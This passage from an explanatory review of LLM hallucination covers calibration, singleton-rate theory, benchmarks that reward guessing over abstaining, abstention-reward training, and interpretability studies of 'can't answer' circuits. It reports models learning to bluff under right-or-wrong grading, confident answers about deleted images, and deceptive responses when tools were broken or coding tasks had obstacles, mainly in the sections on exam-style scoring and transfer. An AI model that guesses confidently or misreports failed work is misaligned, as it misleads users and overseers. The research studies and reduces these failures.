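A small *δ* is a weak form of calibration. The usual, stronger form requires confidence to match accuracy at every level, while *δ* compares the model with its training distribution at a single threshold. Even a model that has learned nothing and treats all strings as equally likely has a small *δ*. This weak form requires no knowledge, so it can't keep a model from inventing birthdays.

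Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the argument from strings to the meaning of answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They grouped 50 sampled answers to each question by meaning, as for semantic entropy, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where this share is 70%. It could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of its most common answer on those questions, if it can estimate its confidence before it starts writing. The researchers therefore predicted that base models would be calibrated on questions they answer directly, but not necessarily on those they reason through step by step.

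They largely found this across more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, and larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. Base models were underconfident on mathematics problems that they reasoned through. Their most common final answer to a grade-school problem was nearly always right, but they gave it less often than its accuracy warranted.

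A calibrated base model that has never seen a particular person's birthday gives scattered dates when asked for it repeatedly. The scatter is a sign that the model is guessing, which counts against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that a model can't detect its own interpolation, but a user who asks only once doesn't see it.

### Confidence after post-training

Post-training often weakens this warning. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, assistants were typically overconfident. Among three versions of the same seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, the base version and one trained further on example conversations were fairly well calibrated, but a version then trained to favor preferred responses over rejected ones was not. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same pattern for a small Qwen model on seven benchmarks, where imitating examples produced calibrated confidence and training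 on rewards or preferences produced overconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found the most overconfidence when the reward depended only on correctness.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) investigates whether part of the problem comes from the chat format. The review *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that assistants are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it.

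Researchers can also ask an assistant to state its confidence as a percentage. This differs from the probability of a string or the agreement among repeated answers, and recent measurements of it vary widely. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence but was correct about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), two GPT-6 models were clearly overconfident at judging whether texts contained hallucinations. Among the comparison models, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model explained 15%, so a single calibration score for a model can be misleading.

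ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from early 2026 or before. They scored each stated probability with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and honestly reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, slightly better than a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the honest guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

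Fifty of the questions, like the birthday question, had answers that no model could know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026. The models usually reported 25% on these, even though they guessed right more often than that. Even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on them, and its overconfidence came mostly from spatial puzzles and questions about specific words in famous books. Models may thus recognize a complete gap in knowledge more easily than a half-remembered passage or a faulty chain of reasoning. However, the benchmark made this easier by asking for a probability every time and offering a fixed set of answers, from which a model had to choose even if it recognized it was guessing.

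These results support the calibration account's claim that post-training can make false answers sound more certain than they should. But a well-calibrated base model also invents a date, so miscalibration isn't the source of the error.

The two kinds of calibration can even conflict. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that has learned not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in the sense of *δ*, because it abstains where its training text would have given an answer. They also warn against measuring hallucination by the calibration of stated confidence. A model that always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated if its answers are always wrong, and has the worst possible score if they are always right.

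### Testing the singleton prediction

Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence using only the item before it. Each fact was a row of film data with an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to 50%. The bound allows the hallucination rate to be this far below the singleton rate because miscalibration rose too. Bigram models also make some errors because they use only the previous item, which lets them splice together parts of two true facts.

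Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four transformers, two versions each of the older models T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, data with fewer singletons led to fewer hallucinations. Next, they deliberately added miscalibration while keeping the singleton rate at 27.65%. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training, the smaller T5 model hallucinated about 40% less. Its factual recall stayed about as accurate as before, though it would have kept improving without the repetition.

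In GPT-2, late repetition made hallucinations more common, and only repetition at the start of training reduced them, by 8% to 10%. Like the model that always names January 1, this result shows that miscalibration can either raise or lower the hallucination rate. The study's independence is open to question, because the journal lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, who appear to be Kalai and Vempala.

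A newer experiment concerns facts that do follow some pattern. Kalai and Vempala's original theory treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. True ones are so rare among them that a model has almost no chance of guessing one. In chemistry, however, known materials make some untested formulas more plausible than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, call this plausible region the frontier. If a model's guesses there have an average probability *γ* of being true, then for each hallucination it makes the following number of discoveries:

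$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

When *γ* is 0.5, the model makes one discovery per hallucination. When *γ* is 0.1, it makes one for every nine.

Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to propose materials with given properties, and varied the share of training examples that were singletons, meaning their combination of elements appeared only once. In tests on held-out materials from the same database, models trained with a higher share of singletons proposed more correct new formulas but also more false ones. In a separate test on materials added to the database later, models trained for one pass through the second stage of training data made more discoveries as the share of singletons rose. With three or five passes, calibration worsened as the share rose, and discoveries no longer increased.

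This fits the gap-filling account well, because the same extrapolation beyond the data produced both the discoveries and the errors. It also shows that the theorem's figures apply only to facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. Both experiments used fine-tuning data that the researchers had arranged, and Uzunoglu and colleagues counted combinations of elements, not individual facts. Neither experiment measured singletons in a large model's pretraining text, so the 20% example is still a theoretical prediction.

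### Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK

Theorem 2 covers any algorithm that turns *N* training examples into a probability distribution, so replacing the transformer would not solve the problem of the unknown birthday. The *Nature* version gives next-word prediction a more prominent place in the explanation, but it uses the term to mean splitting the probability of a text into the probabilities of its successive words, which is possible for any distribution. The theorem therefore supports the milder gap-filling account, in which a model invents because it imitates a distribution whose facts it has only partly seen, rather than the claim that the transformer is to blame.

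For other errors, a model's design does matter. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7. The input determines the answer, so there is no gap to fill, but the model receives the word as the tokens D/EEP/SEE/K and not as eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data and conclude that V3 was a worse model for the task. These tests date from May 2025 and don't show how current models perform.

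By the judging argument, if every judge that a given type of model can provide misjudges many strings, then every model of that type must also generate errors. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which predict each word from only the two before it. Suppose "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word in both sentences, so its predictions are the same for both. If the two sentences are equally common, it must produce the wrong ending at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

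Invented references to books and articles may belong to the same group. Kalai and colleagues point out that a publication usually appears in many places, such as its author's web page, other papers and library catalogs, so singletons should be rare among publications. Yet false references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

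This is a problem for any version of the gap-filling account that locates the gaps only in the training data. A defender could say that a model has a gap wherever it can't use a constraint, even if the constraint exists. But that definition would make every error a gap, unless researchers could identify the weakness before the model failed. They can for letter counting, because they know in advance how the software splits a word into tokens. For references, they would need to measure how well a model retains titles it has seen many times.

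### A system that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable and give a simple counterexample. Their system combines a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, with a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8. It answers any question in the database and any properly written calculation, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database entries are correct, the system never hallucinates.

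Such a system doesn't contradict the theorem. Like the model that always abstains, it isn't built to match the distribution of human writing, so its *δ* is large. The theorem therefore shows that errors are unavoidable for base models that fit their training text closely, but leaves open what later training or added software can do. In OpenAI's summary, Kalai and colleagues likewise argue that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

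The counterexample is weaker against Ackermann and Emanuilov, because a database with a fixed reply for any question it can't answer is the kind of outside check they recommend. The pretraining theorem also doesn't settle whether training alone can teach a neural network to decline the birthday question, because it concerns models before anyone has rewarded them for abstaining.

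## Exam-style scoring and training that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often fails to stop models from inventing birthdays because developers compare models on tests that reward guessing.

### Why guessing pays under right-or-wrong grading

Kalai and colleagues call a grader binary if it gives every response either 0 or 1, and every abstention 0. Their Observation 1 is that abstaining is never the best response under such a grader, whatever probability the model taking the test assigns to each response earning the point. Some response must earn the point, so at least one has a probability above zero of earning it. That response's average score is therefore higher than the 0 an abstention always gets.

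The advantage of guessing can be tiny. A model that names a random date for each of 3,650 unknown birthdays will get about ten right and 3,640 wrong. Right-or-wrong grading still ranks it above a model that declines to answer any of them.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions). Nine give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades each answer from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Three of the other nine also use a language model to check answers. These graders sometimes accept wrong answers, which further rewards bluffing.

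Benchmarks influence a model only indirectly, through the versions that developers choose to release. Reinforcement learning has a more direct effect, because software samples several of the model's answers to a question and makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. If only correct answers earn a reward, this training can reinforce a lucky guess but never an abstention. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on that family of models, acknowledges that models may learn overconfidence this way, even when their reasoning shows they are uncertain. The review of benchmarks is only indirect evidence for the incentive account, since it covers published tests and not the rewards companies use in training.

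### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. If a model's answer has a probability *c* of being right, its average score is

$$c - k(1-c)$$

This is zero when *k* = *c*/(1 − *c*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the grader should therefore set the penalty at

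$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The 2025 preprint misprints the middle value as 2, which would correspond to a threshold of about 67%. The average scores for an answer are as follows:

| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
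| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Deducting points for wrong answers is an old idea, used in exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add two conditions. The instructions for each question should state the confidence threshold for answering, so that one model can be the best at every threshold by answering exactly when its confidence is high enough. They call this ability behavioral calibration. They also want the penalties in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if hundreds of others still reward guessing.

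Whether every benchmark should penalize wrong answers is debatable. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, blames major benchmarks for perpetuating hallucination in its post *AA-Omniscience* (2025), but distinguishes factual questions from tasks such as writing new software features, where an attempt that might fail is still useful. Kalai and colleagues propose adding confidence targets even to SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. A penalty also has no effect on errors that a model is sure about. A model that gives a popular misconception a 95% chance of being right will repeat it under any penalty below 19.

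Web search doesn't remove the incentive either. A model that searches and finds nothing still gains by guessing if the grader is binary.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

The *Nature* version of the argument adds an experiment to test whether models respond to a stated penalty. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. An older model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. The guide to the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, describes this procedure but does not list results by model.

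In the open-rubric condition, the prompt states the scoring rule, with a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for an error. In the closed-rubric condition, the model sees only the question. Its answers can't depend on the penalty, so the researchers collect them once and score them four times, once for each penalty. The model and its knowledge are the same in both conditions. If a higher stated penalty makes a model abstain more, and the answers it still gives are more often right, the model had some ability to judge its answers but wasn't using it.

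The researchers also tried to reduce hallucinations by asking each question twice and replacing the answer with "I don't know" if the two answers disagreed. If the first answer has a 30% chance of being right, replacing it loses 0.3 points on average when wrong answers carry no penalty, but gains 1.8 points when each wrong answer carries a 3-point penalty. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject this safeguard even when it prevents more than two errors for every right answer it loses.

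The experiment changes only the prompt, so it tests how existing models respond to a rule, not whether different rewards would have produced different models.

### Rewarding "I don't know" during training

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen-3-4B and Granite-3.3-2B, on questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Each question had four possible answers plus "I don't know", and they prompted the model to answer only if it was certain. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one −1. They varied the reward for abstaining, *r*, between training runs.

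An answer with a probability *c* of being right earns 2*c* − 1 on average, so abstaining pays when *c* is below (1 + *r*)/2. The results show the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

| Reward for abstaining | Abstaining pays below a confidence of | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained | Granite: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 |
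| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

The run with a reward of −0.5 resembles an ordinary exam. The best of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being right, so abstaining never beats the best guess. Both models abstained on about 7% of questions before this training and on none afterward, although the prompt still included the instruction to answer only if certain. This is direct evidence for the incentive account, at least in small models.

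The other runs show that a reward can also teach a model when to abstain, though far from perfectly. Between the lowest and highest rewards, Qwen's wrong answers fell by 29.0 points and its right answers by 12.6. If Qwen had declined 41% of the questions at random, it would have answered about 36% of all questions right and 23% wrong, compared with the actual 48% and 10%.

The loss looks larger when measured against the untrained model, with right answers falling by 17.4 points and errors by 17.0. Part of the drop in right answers came from the training rather than from abstaining, since the run that never abstained also lost accuracy.

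Granite was less stable. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, it answered only about a fifth of the questions but got 71% of those right, up from 49% in the run without abstentions. With a reward of 0.3, it declined every question, earning 0.3 points per question. Under that reward, the selective answers it gave at the previous setting would have earned 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.78 × 0.3, or about 0.32 points per question, a gain of only about 0.02 over always declining.

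On open-ended mathematics problems, the reward alone did not teach Granite to abstain. Its share of correct answers rose from 46% to 66%, but it never answered "I don't know". Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes, and Granite had abstained on 0.03% of these problems before training. The software sampled eight answers per problem, so at that rate an abstention would appear for about one problem in 400.

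Jha and colleagues therefore first trained the model to imitate examples in which a random 30% of the correct answers had been replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, wrong answers fell by 8 percentage points, but right answers fell by 31. Replacing answers only on questions the model had missed worked even worse, with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. Jha and colleagues suspect that these examples contained too many abstentions, about 60%, for the model to recover. The tests used only about 100 questions, so small differences between runs may be due to chance.

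### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

Larger models show a similar pattern, though comparing them is less clean. On SimpleQA without web access, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything, while its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined about half the questions. The first three columns of figures below come from OpenAI, with abstentions for the two larger models calculated as the remainder. The last three columns rescore the same answers, in points per 100 questions:

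| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54 | 8 | −84 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 55 | 15 | −65 |

Kalai and colleagues point out that o4-mini beats the other small model on accuracy. Its lead is only 2 percentage points, while its error rate is 49 percentage points higher. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse that ranking.

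The penalty also determines which of the two GPT-5 models ranks higher. With a penalty of 1, gpt-5-thinking scores higher because it answers more questions correctly, but with a penalty of 3 the smaller model overtakes it. Both would then score below a model that declined every question. But the models weren't told about any penalty, and they might have abstained more if they had been.

The smallest model in the family, gpt-5-thinking-nano, abstained on 58% of the questions. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a small model can sometimes detect its limits more easily. For example, a model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in that language, but one with limited ability has to assess whether it can answer correctly.

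OpenAI changed more than the reward between these generations, so the table can't show how much of the difference came from rewards.

### Accuracy and abstention on AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a public benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. Its original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

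Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which it defines as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so a model can know a great deal and still have a high rate. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score because it guessed less. Only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

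Later results show the same separation. The net score and accuracy, or the net score and hallucination rate, are enough to work out roughly how each model's answers were divided:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 44 | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

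In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but came third on net score because it hardly ever abstained. GPT-6 Astra later ranked first on net score, even though Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate, at 67%.

The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which dropped questions that had become too easy, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the other two rows. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy and net score, but it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. Versions of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, about 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest, 8%, so a low rate is weak evidence of how much a model knows.

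A new model can abstain more often than its predecessor without being less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. But a new model may also know more or reason better, and researchers can't use the benchmark to separate the effects of those changes from the effect of different training rewards.

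### Deleted images and the limits of transfer

In one test, OpenAI deleted all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about images. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning. Nothing in the input constrained either model's answers, so the lack of constraint alone can't explain why o3 invented them so much more often.

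OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking for situations like this. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some had broken tools, some had coding obstacles that the model couldn't overcome, and some lacked important content that OpenAI had removed from the user's request. The improvement over o3 was much larger on tests that resembled this training:

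| Test and type of failure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted images: confident answer | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Broken browsing tools: deceptive response | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Coding tasks with obstacles: deceptive response | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| AbstentionBench: failure to abstain when it should | 56% | 47% | 16% |
| SimpleQA: wrong answer | 46% | 40% | 13% |

AbstentionBench contains questions that are underspecified, based on false premises or impossible to answer, so it partly overlaps with the training. Even so, gpt-5-thinking failed to abstain on nearly half of the questions where it should have.

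These results give some support to Ackermann and Emanuilov's view of abstention as a learned pattern. But a model can also detect a missing image or an error message more easily than a gap in its own knowledge, which could explain the same results. OpenAI's findings on long answers complicate both explanations. It reports that, even without web access, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on two sets of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers. A model can leave a doubtful detail out of a long answer, but on a SimpleQA question it must either give the detail or decline to answer.

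Qwen's results on the medical questions are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that rewards change only style. Only the reward for abstaining changed, while the model, questions and training method stayed the same, and the additional abstentions mainly replaced wrong answers. A defender of the claim could reply that Qwen had learned which medical questions tend to be difficult and would still invent answers in other subjects. Jha and colleagues trained and tested it on questions from the same collection, so the experiment does not rule this out.

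## Signals inside the model that an answer is unknown

Ackermann and Emanuilov claim that a model can't detect when it has gone beyond what it learned. Researchers can test this by examining the model's hidden states. In a transformer, a hidden state is a long list of numbers for each token, which every layer updates. If hidden states differ reliably between questions a model can answer and questions it can't, the model contains a signal that it could use to abstain. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the response changes.

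### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a partial copy of it out of 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. They traced which features made a particular next token more or less likely, then checked their conclusions by strengthening or weakening those features in the original model.

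In one test, Lindsey and colleagues gave a model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". The model didn't recognize the name and continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the same question in chat format, it replied that it had no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The model lacked the fact both times, and the researchers attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which trained it to avoid such guesses when it acts as an assistant.

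In chat format, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the model is asked about Michael Jordan's sport, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features for Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened these features for Jordan, it sometimes gave responses such as "Underspecified".

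This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and when the researchers weakened them substantially, the model declined to answer. It also declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

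Lindsey and colleagues' examples show that such a mechanism exists in one model, but not how often it works. They say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the effects required very strong interventions.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state down into a few directions from a large dictionary. Some directions were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown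 ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

To test whether these directions affect behavior, the researchers used steering, which adds a multiple of a direction *d* to the hidden state *x*:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

The chat version of Gemma 2 2B received 100 questions about unknown names. Steering with the unknown-name direction made it decline almost every time, while steering with the known-name direction made it decline slightly less often. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights greatly reduced its refusals. Steering also affected recall. The unknown-name direction reduced attention to a name, even a known one, in the later parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about it. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

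The dictionary came from the base model, yet its directions controlled refusals in the chat model. The signal therefore seems to arise during pretraining, and fine-tuning then connects it to abstention. This is hard to reconcile with the view that abstention is only a pattern of words a model has learned to imitate.

However, the signal doesn't always affect what a model reports about itself. When Ferrando and colleagues asked whether the model was sure it knew a given name, it favored "yes" even for unknown names. They also looked for a direction that could predict wrong answers when a chat model didn't decline to answer. The best one in the older Gemma 2B had an AUROC of 0.732, which is the probability that it scores a random wrong answer above a random correct one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Errors could be detected, but much less reliably than unfamiliar names.

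### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly a model favors answering before it has written anything. They compiled a set *A* of 17 tokens that can open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "I", and put all other tokens in a set *C*. With *z* for the raw score of each token, the margin for a question *x* is

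$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in C} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in A} z_t(x)$$

If the best answering token scores 12 and the best abstaining token scores 10, the margin is 2 and the model favors answering. A negative margin means it favors abstaining. With greedy decoding, the sign of the margin matched the model's full response 97.6% of the time.

The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Each model received 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, half for fitting and half for testing. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are about things nobody knows, such as future events. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Those in MuSiQue depend on several documents, one of which the benchmark's designers removed.

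The mean AUROC was 0.811, so an answerable question had a larger margin than an unanswerable one about 81% of the time. Results ranged from 0.640 for Llama 3B on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.913 for Qwen 9B on MuSiQue. Even so, the margin favored answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average. The models also made the opposite mistake about as often:

| Model | Favored answering an unanswerable question | Favored abstaining on an answerable question |
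|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 11% | 45% |
| Ministral 14B | 36% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 25% |
| Average of all ten | 27% | 29% |

Nguyen and colleagues describe the problem as excessive commitment to answering, which fits some of the models better than others. Qwen 9B rarely answered an unanswerable question, but it favored declining nearly half of the questions it could have answered.

### An early push and a late correction

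To find out which parts of the network produce the margin, Nguyen and colleagues treated it as a sum of contributions from attention heads and MLP blocks, which process each token's hidden state separately. A positive contribution pushes the model toward answering and a negative one toward abstaining. They selected the 72 to 87 most promising components in each model and proceeded as follows:

1. They gave each component an adjustable gate, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on).
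2. They tuned all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
3. From that starting point they tuned the gates twice more, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate.

The researchers labeled a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. They treated components whose gates followed the pressure as irrelevant. The remaining components, which they call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of each network, with a median of 5.2%.

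Contributions pushed toward answering through the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually abstained. The total then dropped sharply when the model correctly abstained. When it wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to change the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an early push to answer builds up and a later correction is often too weak to overturn it.

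Their labels should be read with some caution, because the gating method compares a component's contributions on the two kinds of question. In one of their own examples, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes toward answering in both cases, but the method labels it abstention-promoting. Further experiments are therefore needed to establish whether the labels describe what the components do.

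In one such experiment, the researchers removed each group of components. Without the abstention-promoting group, the models switched from abstaining to answering on 17.1% of all test questions and the other way on 7.8%, as the label would suggest. Removing the commitment-promoting group should have made the models abstain more, but they switched to answering on 31.7% of questions and to abstaining on only 3.4%. It also lowered the AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.03 for the abstention-promoting group and about 0.07 for random components. The commitment-promoting components therefore seem to help the models distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, not just push them to answer.

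In another experiment, the researchers multiplied the output of each group by three. The last column averages the two error rates:

| Change to the network | Answered an unanswerable question | Declined an answerable question | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% | 30.8% |
| Commitment-promoting components × 3 | 41.8% | 21.0% | 31.4% |
| Abstention-promoting components × 3 | 19.7% | 41.5% | 30.6% |

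Both changes replaced one kind of error with the other and left the total almost the same, as moving a threshold would. The two groups of components differed more clearly when multiplied by 100 or 1,000. At that scale, amplifying the commitment-promoting components nearly eliminated needless abstentions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones left most of the false answers in place. This supports the view that the abstention components can correct a decision but can't reliably determine it.

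### A better rule for abstaining

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to decide when each model should abstain. The network received the separate contributions of the circuit's components, plus some summary figures, and learned from questions labeled answerable or unanswerable. On test questions, it decided correctly 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin.

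Most of this improvement came from answering more questions rather than from hallucinating less. Needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of the answerable questions. Since half the test questions were answerable, the reported accuracy implies that false answers fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5% of the unanswerable ones.

The result still shows that the network contains more information about answerability than its output reflects. A linear classifier with the same inputs gained 10.6 points, so most of the information was easy to extract. A policy trained on the same number of randomly chosen components reached only 69.4%, about the same as the margin alone. But the information isn't confined to the circuit, since HaMI, an existing detector that uses entire hidden states, averaged 79.2%.

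The researchers also applied the policies, without further training, to two benchmarks they hadn't used before, HotpotQA and SelfAware. They added Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, after finding a circuit and training a policy for each. The policy beat the margin in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 6.9 points overall and 6.3 points for the two larger models. A policy that had only memorized one benchmark's phrasing probably wouldn't have transferred this well. But the new benchmarks resemble the old ones, since HotpotQA replaces the relevant passages with misleading ones and SelfAware's unanswerable questions have no definitive answer.

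None of these benchmarks tests cases like the unknown birthday, where an answer exists but the model never learned it. The study excludes wrong answers to answerable questions. Some of its labels are also debatable. One KUQ question is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3B answered that data sharing and patient engagement could. The study counted this as a failure to abstain, although many people would find the answer reasonable.

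### Familiar subjects and false associations

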